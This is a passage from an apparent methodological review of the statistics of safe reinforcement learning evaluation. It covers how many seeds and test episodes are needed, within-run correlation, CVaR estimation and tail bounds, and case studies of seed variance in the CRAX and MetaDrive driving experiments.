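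The same components appear up to three times among the 54 units, so the units are not independent evidence about new components. Zhu and Chang chose the component as their unit before the test and based their safety claim on the 13.9% bound. Counting all 3,456,000 simulated episodes in their experiment would have brought the bound close to zero, but they state that an episode is "not an independent statistical unit". Similarly, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning of language models, treats the training seed as the unit and warns that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds.

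### Comparing the averages of two methods

Most papers compare a new method with an old one. If each training run gives one score, such as a success rate or a violation rate, the number of runs needed per method is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the methods' averages and σ is now the standard deviation of the scores across runs. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the first factor is the 7.85 used earlier for comparing policies.

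Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, brought this kind of calculation to deep reinforcement learning, where papers commonly used five runs or fewer. They first compared two groups of five runs of the same program, with the same settings, on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. A standard test still found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then compared two different variants of an algorithm. Five runs of each gave p = 0.1, and they calculated that with five runs the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one observed. Ten runs of each would cut this to 19%. When they trained ten of each, p fell to 0.0037.

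*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, it takes about 16 runs per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma concludes that many published gains of 2 points are based on too few runs. Reducing σ can raise statistical power as much as adding runs does. One of Verma's setups, which stored the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format, had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7.

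The σ in the formula must be the standard deviation between complete training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between saved versions within a run, or the sampling error of a finite test set, instead. Researchers usually estimate σ from a pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate σ. In their example, a pilot of five runs could plausibly underestimate σ by 40%, which would lead researchers to plan for 7 runs when they need 17.

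Small pilots are even riskier in safety experiments. If one run in ten produces a bad policy, a pilot of ten runs contains no bad policy 35% of the time, and the estimate of σ will then be close to zero. Even a pilot of 20 runs contains none 12% of the time.

Violation rates also need a version of the formula that includes the noise from a finite number of test episodes. Rutterford and colleagues give one that uses the coefficient of variation, written v here:

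n = 1 + 7.85 × [(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m + v²(p₁² + p₂²)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1 is a correction for small numbers of runs. Suppose a new method has an average violation rate of 0.5% and the old one 1%, and v is 1 for both, meaning that the standard deviation between runs equals the average. Researchers then need 87 runs per method with 100 test episodes per run, or 45 with 1,000 episodes per run. Even with unlimited testing, they need 41. If one run in ten produces all the violations, v is 3 and the minimum rises to about 354 runs per method. These minimums are the same for a comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, because with unlimited testing only the ratio of the two rates matters.

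### When the number of runs is fixed

A laboratory can often afford only a fixed number of training runs. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a simple check for medical trials with the same problem. The check is to multiply the number of independent observations the comparison would need per group by ρ. If the result exceeds the number of clusters per group, no cluster size is large enough.

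An example is a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each group. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% takes 385 independent mothers per group. If ρ is 0.005, 385 × ρ is 1.9, and 22 mothers per team are enough. If ρ is 0.07, 385 × ρ is 27, which is more than 20, so 20 teams are too few however many mothers take part. The smallest rise they can detect is then 12 percentage points.

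For policies, telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 independent episodes per group. This means at least 24 runs per method at ρ = 0.005, and at least 234 at ρ = 0.05. Staying close to the minimum wastes test episodes. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* advises checking whether a few extra clusters (here, training runs) would allow much smaller ones. At ρ = 0.005, each policy needs about 7,200 test episodes with 24 runs but about 700 with 30, so six more runs reduce the testing per method from about 170,000 episodes to about 21,000.

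Researchers can also train both methods from the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair, a design that *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines for simulations whose agents learn. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − r. Pairing helps only if a shared seed makes both methods do well or badly together, which may not happen if the two algorithms use their random numbers differently.

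*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses paired runs to compare an agent that has memory with one that lacks it on a small grid task. It separates the variation due to training seeds, maps and test episodes, using 30 pairs of runs, each tested several times. Detecting a difference in success rate of 20 percentage points takes 3 pairs, 10 points takes 11 and 5 points takes 43. Testing each policy three times instead of once reduces the 43 pairs only to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

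More testing does help when the outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run learned the task. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved policies with new random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Because of this noise, it takes 93 pairs to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs, or 46 if each run is evaluated three times. A safety paper that labels each run as safe or unsafe from a short test may have the same problem if many policies are near the threshold.

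Maps add a third level to the model. Estimating the difference between the two agents to within 5 points takes 21 pairs for the 64 fixed test maps but 178 pairs for new maps, and in the second case Reveron-Fonseca recommends adding maps instead. A safety test that reuses a small set of hazard layouts is also limited in how precisely it can estimate results on new layouts, no matter how many policies it covers.

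### Exact tests with very few runs

The formulas above rely on normal approximations, which are doubtful for three or five runs. Exact permutation tests avoid these approximations. If two methods are equivalent, the labels on their runs are arbitrary, so researchers can list every way of assigning the labels and count how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. If every run of the new method is safer than every run of the old one, that is the most extreme of the 20 arrangements, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A larger difference cannot lower it. The two-sided p-value is 0.10, and any correction for testing on several tasks makes a significant result impossible. Four runs per method give 70 arrangements and a minimum one-sided p-value of 0.014, and five runs give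 252 arrangements and a minimum of 0.004.

For paired runs, the test goes through every possible combination of signs for the differences. With three pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.125, and a two-sided value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. In Reveron-Fonseca's ten-pair comparisons, the two-sided p-value was 0.002, the minimum for ten pairs, whenever the same agent did better in all ten. This was true for gaps of both 4.5 and 34.1 percentage points, so an interval is needed to estimate the size of a difference.

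*Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that the paired test needs more than equal averages to be valid. Either the two labels must be interchangeable within each pair, or the differences must be symmetric about zero. Violation rates are often lopsided, with many near zero and a few large ones. A low p-value is then evidence that the methods differ in some way, but not necessarily that the new one has a lower average.

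Counts of unsafe runs contain even less information. If three of five runs of the old method are unsafe and none of five runs of the new method are, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.083. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if at least four of the old method's five runs were unsafe. With ten runs of each method, four unsafe runs of the old method and none of the new are enough (p = 0.043).

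A t-test can give a smaller p-value from three runs, but only by assuming that scores are roughly normal. It can't be computed if neither method records any violations, since the estimated standard deviations are then zero. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed runs, tend to be too narrow when runs are few. Colas and colleagues repeatedly split runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, and the bootstrap showed a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Tetteh and Fleming's driving study used ten runs per method, so its bootstrap interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

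### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

Suppose a training run costs C, a test episode costs c and the total budget is B. Then k runs with m episodes each cost k(C + mc), so k = B/(C + mc). Putting this into the variance of the estimated average rate gives

(σ²/B) × [Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + mcρ + C(1 − ρ)/m],

where σ² is again the variance of a single episode's outcome. Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

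m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, derive the same rule for the number of patients in a therapy group. The rule does not depend on the total budget, so a larger budget should go toward more runs, with the same number of episodes in each.

Suppose a training run takes 10 million simulator steps and a test episode takes 1,000. If compute is proportional to steps, a run uses as much compute as 10,000 episodes. With ρ = 0.05, the best m is √(10,000 × 19), or about 436. The table compares designs that use the same compute as ten runs with 1,000 episodes each, with fractional runs allowed so that the totals match exactly.

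| Episodes per run | Runs the budget buys | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.05 | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 183 | 991 |
| 436 | 10.5 | 202 | 3,202 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 196 | 5,003 |
| 3,161 | 8.4 | 166 | 6,351 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 110 | 5,000 |

At ρ = 0.05, any test length from 100 to 1,000 episodes is nearly as good as the optimum. Training takes up so much of the budget here that shortening the tests frees up enough for hardly any additional runs. At ρ = 0.001, a test of 100 episodes wastes most of the value of the training, and the best length is about 3,161. Since ρ tends to be small when violations are rare, the common practice of testing each policy on 100 episodes or fewer suits frequent violations much better than rare ones.

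The rule minimises the error in the average violation rate. Researchers who instead want to bound the share of bad runs should test each policy just long enough to detect a bad one and use the rest of their budget for more training runs. If a policy counts as bad when it fails in 1% of episodes, 299 test episodes will include at least one failure with 95% probability.

Nobody knows ρ before the experiment, and underestimating it reduces power more when there are few runs. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers trials planned for 80% power with ρ = 0.005. If the true value is 0.01, power falls to 77.7% with 20 clusters per group and to 70.8% with five. Candel and van Breukelen recommend planning for the largest plausible ρ, which guarantees at least the intended power at every smaller value. For policies, following this recommendation means using more training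 runs and fewer episodes per run.

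## Theory: how many episodes an estimate of tail cost needs

The bounds so far are for violation rates. A claim that the worst episodes are mild needs an estimate of what those episodes cost.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is a cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. For an episode cost C,

VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ 1 − α.

CVaR is the average of VaR over the whole tail:

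CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u du, integrated over u from 0 to α.

When costs vary continuously, CVaR is the average cost of the episodes above VaR_α. The integral matters when many episodes have the same cost. The earlier policy, which costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, has a VaR of 0 at 10%. The episodes above that value average 1,000 and those at or above it average 10, but CVaR is 100. VaR would still be 0 if those 1% of episodes cost a million each, which is a good reason to prefer CVaR for safety.

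Actuaries usually write 95% where this definition has α = 5%, and some computer scientists average the lowest outcomes instead of the highest.

To estimate CVaR from n test episodes, researchers sort the costs and average the nα highest. A test of 500 episodes therefore gives five observations for the worst 1%.

### The standard error of the estimate

Manistre and Hancock (2008), in *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”*, give a formula that actuaries use for insurance reserves. For large samples, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately

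[Var(C | C > VaR_α) + (1 − α)(CVaR_α − VaR_α)²] / (nα).

The first term is the usual variance of an average over nα episodes. The second arises because the test also estimates where the tail begins, and an error in that estimate shifts the average.

Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The 1% VaR is 4.61 and the 1% CVaR is 5.61. The variance within the tail is 1, and so is the squared gap between CVaR and VaR. With 500 episodes, the variance of the CVaR estimate is (1 + 0.99 × 1)/(500 × 0.01) = 1.99/5, so its standard error is 0.63, or 11% of the true value. For the average cost over the same 500 episodes, the standard error is 4.5% of the true value.

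An exact calculation gives a standard error of 0.62, so the formula works well here even with five tail episodes. The estimate is too low by about 0.10 on average. Manistre and Hancock note that this downward bias occurs in general but is usually much smaller than the sampling error.

Tail cost is fairly easy to estimate when the tail is exponential. The next table compares exponential tails with a heavier tail, in which the cost is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5). It gives the number of episodes needed, according to the formula, for a standard error of 5% of the true value.

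| Quantity | Exponential cost | Heavy-tailed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 400 | 320 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 700 | 3,800 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2,500 | 38,000 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 13,000 | 380,000 |

With 500 episodes of the heavy-tailed cost, the standard error of the 1% CVaR is 44% of its value, while that of the 1% VaR is 18%. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) describes the same pattern for heavy-tailed financial losses. It also warns that treating the VaR as known, which drops the second term, understates the error.

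### A failure that the test never shows

To use the formula, researchers must estimate the variance within the tail from the same few tail episodes. Suppose the exponential policy also has a rare failure that has a cost of 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 episodes. Such failures then make up one in a hundred of the worst 1% of episodes and raise the 1% CVaR from 5.6 to about 15.6.

A test of 500 episodes contains no such failure 95% of the time. The researchers then get an estimate of about 5.5 with a standard error of about 0.6, so they will be confident in an estimate that is about a third of the true value, 15.6. In the other 5% of tests, the failure is one of the five worst episodes and the estimate jumps to about 205.

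With the true variance, the formula correctly gives a standard error of 45 for 500 episodes, but nobody can estimate that variance from a test in which the failure did not happen. It takes about 30,000 episodes to see the failure at least once with 95% probability, and about 410,000 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true CVaR.

### Bounds that assume no particular shape

Some bounds hold for any distribution of costs. The main tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Write F(x) for the true fraction of episodes that cost at most x, and F̂(x) for the fraction in the test. With probability at least 1 − δ, F̂(x) exceeds F(x) by no more than

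ε = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

at every x simultaneously. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.122 for 100 episodes and 0.039 for 1,000. If 3% of 1,000 test episodes cost more than 50, for example, the true share is at most 6.9%.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a CVaR bound of this type, and Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, put it in a form that is easier to read. Let b be the highest possible cost. The least favourable distribution that the inequality allows has a fraction ε of all episodes at cost b, followed by the worst episodes of the test. This gives

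CVaR_α ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × (estimated CVaR at level α − ε).

If ε is at least α, the entire tail could consist of unseen episodes at the maximum cost, so the bound is b. At 95% confidence, a test needs more than about 150 episodes to lower the bound below b for the worst 10%, 15,000 for the worst 1% and 1.5 million for the worst 0.1%.

Every method needs either b or some other assumption, because a finite test can always miss a sufficiently rare event, and if that event's cost is unlimited, so is the amount it can add to the CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper mistakenly stated that its upper bound did not depend on the maximum. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* after a reader noticed it.

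Averages have the same problem. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) added DKW intervals to a model checking tool. For one model with no known maximum, 100 simulations gave an estimated average of 13.1 and an interval from 10.1 to infinity. The interval for CVaR was finite, from 4.6 to 10.1, because CVaR here was the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes, which a few enormous values cannot affect. VaR doesn't need a known maximum either. The highest cost in 299 episodes is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 1% VaR, by the same reasoning as Wilks' formula.

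In a simulator, b is usually easy to work out. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit, each of the 1,000 steps has a cost of 0 or 1, so b is 1,000. Navigation tasks can add the costs of several kinds of violation in one step, which makes b larger. For a real robot, there may be no obvious maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) replaces the maximum with an assumption about how fast the tail falls off, but that assumption requires constants that researchers can't get from a short test.

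The DKW bound is also very loose for safe policies. It uses the same margin at every cost, although the observed share of episodes above a given cost varies much less from test to test in the tail than in the middle of the distribution. If every test episode costs 0, a tighter bound on CVaR comes from using the exact binomial bound to limit the share of episodes with any cost, then assuming the worst case, in which all of those episodes cost b. After 100 zero-cost episodes, that share is at most 2.95%, so with b = 1,000 the CVaR for the worst 10% is at most 295, compared with 1,000 under the DKW bound.

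| Clean episodes needed to show CVaR ≤ 25, if b = 1,000 | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | 1,197 | 11,982 |
| DKW-based bound | 240,000 | 24 million |

Brown's older bound, from 2007, would need about 330,000 and 3.3 million episodes. Thomas points out that it works better than the DKW bound for small α, but it requires a continuous cost distribution, which a policy with many zero-cost episodes doesn't have. When some test episodes have nonzero costs, researchers can apply the exact method at a few cost levels fixed in advance and divide the permitted error among them.

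### Extrapolating the tail

Hydrologists and insurers often need to estimate events more extreme than any in their data. The standard method, peaks over threshold, fits a curve to the highest observations and extends it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review its theory. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If N of n episodes cost more than u, then for x above u

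P(C > x) ≈ (N/n) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the data. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, ξ = 0 an exponential one, and a negative ξ a tail that ends at a maximum cost. Researchers can read VaR_α off this curve, and for ξ below 1 the CVaR follows:

CVaR_α = VaR_α + [σ + ξ(VaR_α − u)] / (1 − ξ).

*Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) adds a correction to this approach for the approximation error at finite thresholds. A fit to the worst 50 of 500 episodes uses ten times as many observations as a direct estimate for the worst 1%. It also gives an estimate for the worst 0.01%, where a direct estimate would have no episodes to average.

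That answer is often very uncertain. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, which is 0.14 for 50 episodes from the exponential example. The true CVaR for the worst 0.01% is 10.2, but varying ξ across its 95% range, with σ held at its true value, gives estimates from 5.5 to 33.

The method also depends on the threshold. If it is too high, too few observations remain, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary episodes that don't resemble the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold and suggest keeping at least about 20 observations above it. In a test of 100 episodes, those 20 would be the worst fifth, and many of them would not be extreme.

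All of this assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions. Test episodes of one policy can be designed to meet that assumption, but episodes pooled from several training runs cannot. It also assumes that the largest events follow the same pattern as the moderately large ones, which no test design can guarantee.

Rainfall at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela shows how badly a tail estimate can go wrong. In December 1999, 410 mm of rain fell there in one day, almost three times the highest daily total of the preceding 40 years, and that month's floods and landslides killed around 30,000 people. *Model Misspecification in Peaks Over Threshold Analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) fitted the earlier data at two thresholds. The fit at the 97th percentile implied that such a day should occur about once in 600 years, while the fit at the 99th percentile implied once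 in 30 million years. Neither fit looked poor, and in theory the higher threshold should have been better.

Süveges and Davison suspect that the rain came from a mixture of weather processes. A common process with a light tail would produce most of the data near the 99th percentile, while a rarer one with a heavy tail would occasionally produce enormous totals. If so, even with a higher threshold, most of the sample would come from the common process rather than the one that produces the enormous totals.

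A policy's failures can be mixed in the same way. A robot may often clip the edge of a hazard and very rarely fall into one and stay there, and the costs of clipping edges don't show how often it gets stuck. In the example with the rare failure, an exponential tail fitted to the ordinary episodes would put the probability of a cost of 1,000 at about 10^(−434), but the true probability is 10^(−4). There is some evidence of such mixtures in practice. Tetteh and Fleming ran a standard method's policy 200 times on a simulated running task and found a cluster of low-cost episodes and a separate cluster of high-cost ones. The second cluster was obvious because 85 episodes cost more than 250. If it had contained only one episode in 10,000, the test would almost certainly have missed it, and extrapolating from the first cluster would not have predicted it. Forecasts of rare outputs from language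 models can miss rare failures for the same reason.

### Methods that aim to be risk-averse

Training methods that try to reduce CVaR directly, instead of average cost, have the same shortage of data during training that researchers have during testing. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car can take a safe detour or a shortcut through three hazardous cells, where it crashes on about 27% of drives. The car plans from a fixed dataset with only a few observations of each hazardous cell. A planner that minimised CVaR using its best estimate of the crash risk was unsafe while those observations were few, but one that used a set of plausible risks was safe throughout.

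Tetteh and Fleming tested methods that adjust the cost penalty using the ten most recent training episodes. Some of these methods used the CVaR for the worst 10% as their signal, which is the cost of the single worst episode out of ten. They also tested a method that calculates CVaR from a mean and a variance, assuming costs are normally distributed. If that calculation were applied to whole episodes of the policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of them, it would put the CVaR for the worst 1% at about 275, when the true value is 1,000.

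In their 100-episode tests on the walking task, the policy that failed had a CVaR of 28.3 against a limit of 25. If its costs were roughly exponential, the standard error would be about 3.7, so the policy could easily have passed in another 100 episodes. Passes by a similar margin are just as uncertain. On the running task, all three policies had a CVaR of 0, but the exact upper bound for each is still 295, nearly 12 times the limit. A short test can show that a tail is bad much more easily than it can show that a tail is good, because a lower bound on CVaR, unlike an upper bound, doesn't require a maximum cost.

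For a claim about the method, each training run gives only one estimate of the tail. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* considers 30 seeds comfortable for ordinary measures but recommends substantially more for tail measures. Tetteh and Fleming mostly used three. On a navigation task with many hazards, their method's CVaR averaged 358 with a standard deviation of 51 across runs. The 95% t-interval is about 200 to 510, clearly above the limit of 25. On the box-pushing task, the average was 204 and the standard deviation 139, which gives an interval from zero to about 630. Three runs are therefore too few to tell whether the method's average tail cost on that task is above or below the limit.

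The estimate also depends on how a paper combines its runs. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) trains each method ten times and runs each policy for 40 episodes. It pools all 400 episodes and reports the average reward in the worst 10%, which is 40 episodes, or an average of four per policy. Tetteh and Fleming calculate CVaR for each run and then average the results, which can give a very different answer. If one policy in ten has a cost of 100 in every episode and the others have no cost, the average of the ten CVaRs is 10, while the CVaR of the pooled episodes is 100. The average would meet a limit of 25 even though one policy in ten exceeds that limit in every episode.

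Longer tests are feasible when episodes take little compute. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) trains its agent ten times on a small grid task and uses 10,000 test episodes, so the worst 1% contains 100 episodes. For exponential costs, a test of this size would reduce the standard error to about 2.5% of the CVaR. It would still have a 37% chance of missing a failure that happens, on average, once in 10,000 episodes.

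## Experiments that repeat training: how much safety varies between seeds

Researchers have to train a method repeatedly with the same settings to find out how much its policies differ between runs. In an early experiment of this kind, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, then a leading algorithm, ten times on the Half-Cheetah running task and changed only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

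There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will look significant by chance. The experiment therefore shows that two sets of five identical runs can differ sharply, but not how often they do. Colas and colleagues' comparison of identical runs produced another false positive on the same task.

The spread also depends on the algorithm. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, five runs of TRPO gave an average reward of 2,965, with a 95% interval from 2,854 to 3,076. Five runs of another algorithm, DDPG, gave 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. No single number of runs suits both algorithms, and Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend one. They did object to papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number. In a safety experiment, reporting only the best runs would leave out the ones with the most violations.

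### Leaving out extreme runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for comparisons between small numbers of runs. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This works well for average performance because one extreme run can greatly change the mean of ten, and an estimate that ignores that run is steadier and closer to what a user of the method would normally get.

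The purpose of a safety experiment may be to detect the rare bad run. Suppose two of ten runs produce policies that crash in every episode and the other eight produce policies that never crash. The average crash rate is 20%, but the interquartile mean is zero because it discards the most extreme results, including both bad runs.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports a quadrotor experiment in which ten policies trained with CPO, a standard constrained method, flew above a height limit in 30% of all test episodes, but the interquartile mean of their violation rates was 16.7%. These figures fit seven policies that never broke the limit and three that always did. The interquartile mean drops the two best and two worst runs, which would leave one bad run in six, or 16.7%.

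Leaving out a run can still be right if it has a technical fault. In a simulated racing experiment, Tetteh and Fleming found that one of a method's three runs had saved only its initial, untrained policy. Including that policy would have raised the method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1 and its catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%. They excluded the run and explained that it contained no trained policy. That reason would have been just as good if the untrained policy had been safe.

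### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues published a much larger seed study as part of their CRAX benchmark. They trained eight algorithms, seven of them designed for safety, on the easiest level of eight tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination. The study therefore had 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. For each number of seeds, they calculated the 95% confidence interval for the average final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that average. The figures in the second column are averages over the algorithms and over both reward and cost.

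| Seeds | Half-width of the interval in the CRAX study | Half-width of an ordinary t-interval, in standard deviations | Chance of at least one bad run if 5% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 9.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest | 0.72 | 40% |
| 20 | still about 30% on the hardest | 0.47 | 64% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the gains beyond five seeds are small on most tasks, and they use ten in their main experiments. Much of the interval's early narrowing would happen with any data, as the third column shows, because two or three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation that a t-interval has to be very wide. Beyond five seeds, this effect mostly disappears and the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

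On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. More runs on such a task make the average more precise, but they can also include new failures that increase the measured spread.

A small sample can also make results look more consistent across seeds than they are. On two tasks, one with a robot arm and one in which a robot pushes a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. A reader could not have detected this from the three-seed interval, since its width is calculated from the differences between those same three runs.

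The advice about five seeds is reasonable for average reward and average cost, which the study measured, but it does not carry over to rare violations. Suppose a method's policies have an average cost of about 10 in 95% of runs and 400 in the other 5%. The method's true average is 29.5, above the customary limit of 25. But 77% of five-seed experiments would include no 400-cost run, so their average would be near 10 with a narrow interval.

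Unlike the intervals, the last column of the table does not level off after five seeds, because each additional run is as likely as the first to be the bad one.

CRAX runs the simulation and the training together on a graphics processor, and one run of the unconstrained algorithm PPO on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes. The 59 runs needed to show that fewer than 5% of runs are bad would therefore take about 13 hours on a single processor. Testing each policy for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would add 10 million steps to the 500 million used for training, or 2%. Larger tasks and slower simulators need far more computing time, but on tasks like this one, limited computing power is no longer a reason to use only three seeds.

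### Ten seeds in a driving simulator

Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 driving study lists the catastrophe rate (the share of episodes with a cost above 100) for every main run, so readers can calculate how much safety varied between seeds. It compares a standard constrained method with a new one that adds a bonus to the reward. The bonus is based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, and is larger when the scene resembles descriptions of safe driving. The experiments use three settings in the MetaDrive simulator, which differ in map size and traffic density.

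| Setting | Runs per method | Standard method | New method | 95% interval for the change, in points | New method, trained again five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | 25.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | 27.6% |

Tetteh and Fleming produced the last column by accident. They meant to test a different calibration of the bonus, but the calibration was never switched on in this simulator, so they trained the same method again. The catastrophe rates of these identical configurations differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard.

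Differences of this size are unsurprising given how much single runs varied. Across both sets of runs on Hard, the catastrophe rates of individual policies ranged from 0 to 48%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. With that spread, the average of ten runs and the average of five others typically differ by about 7 points by chance alone.

The five extra runs weaken the paper's main result, the fall from 31.6% to 19.4% on Hard. Alone, they would have shown a fall of 4 points. Counting all 15 runs of the new method gives a rate of 22.1% and a fall of 9.5 points, with a 95% t-interval from a rise of 1.7 points to a fall of 20.7. The interval includes zero, so the extra runs cast doubt on even the direction of the effect, which Tetteh and Fleming regard as detectable, though they regard its size as imprecise. Given the spread across all 25 runs on Hard, detecting a true fall of 12.2 points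 with 80% power would take about 19 runs per method, and detecting one of 9.5 points would take about 31.

Nine of the ten seeds on Hard gave a lower rate under the new method, but for the tenth the rate rose from 14% to 40%. An exact test on the ten paired differences gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. Pairing by seed did not reduce the noise here, because the two methods' rates for the same seed were slightly negatively correlated (about −0.3).

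The repeated runs suggest why. Four of the five reused seeds from the original set. With the same method and settings, those four seeds had an average catastrophe rate of 23.0% the first time and 34.5% the second. The fifth policy, from a new seed, had no catastrophes in its 50 episodes. In this software, a seed does not determine the outcome of training, and rerunning an old seed is much like training with a new one. The racing experiments also varied between identical reruns. In four of five pairs, one run's cost was more than twice the other's at some point in training.

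The result on Easy shows why intervals from very few runs need caution. The bootstrap interval for the increase excludes zero, but an exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level with three runs per method. Tetteh and Fleming point this out and treat the increase as an important adverse result without calling it statistically significant.

### What 500 driving episodes are worth

These runs are enough for a rough estimate of ρ, the within-run correlation, on Hard. The 15 policies trained with the new method had an average catastrophe rate of 22.1%. If they had all had exactly that rate, tests of 50 episodes would still have given different results, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The observed standard deviation was 13.1 points. Subtracting the variances leaves

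0.131² − 0.059² ≈ 0.0137

for real differences between policies. The variance of a single episode's outcome is 0.221 × 0.779 ≈ 0.172, so ρ is about 0.0137/0.172, or 0.08.

The main experiment on Hard tested ten policies for 50 episodes each. With ρ = 0.08, the effective sample size is

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.08) ≈ 102.

The 500 episodes therefore give about as much information as 100 independent ones. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points for the method's average rate, when the correct figure is about 4.1. Testing each policy for 1,000 episodes instead of 50 would raise the effective sample size only to about 124.

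The estimate of ρ is uncertain. The ten runs of the standard method give about 0.06, and the ten main runs of the new method, excluding the repetition, give about 0.04. At 0.04, the same 500 episodes would carry as much information as about 170 independent episodes. Someone planning the next experiment from the new method's ten main runs alone would have been too optimistic.

On another simulator, the differences between seeds nearly disappeared. Tetteh and Fleming trained both methods six times on a task in which a small car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving box, and tested each policy for 200 episodes. Catastrophe rates ranged from 8.5% to 16%, a spread hardly wider than 200-episode tests of identical policies would produce. Here ρ is close to zero, so the 1,200 episodes per method gave nearly as much information as 1,200 independent episodes. The averages were 13.2% and 12.7%,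 with an interval for the difference from −3.1 to +1.9 points. So even for the same pair of methods, the value of ρ on one task does not reliably predict its value on another.

In the driving experiment, every policy drove the same 50 scenarios with the same traffic, so the 500 episodes per method cover only 50 different situations. As with reused hazard layouts, this limits how precisely the test can estimate crash rates in new scenarios. An interval that resamples only training runs omits that uncertainty. Sharing scenarios also makes 0.08 a slight underestimate of ρ, because part of the noise subtracted above was common to all the runs. The correct value could be about 0.1.

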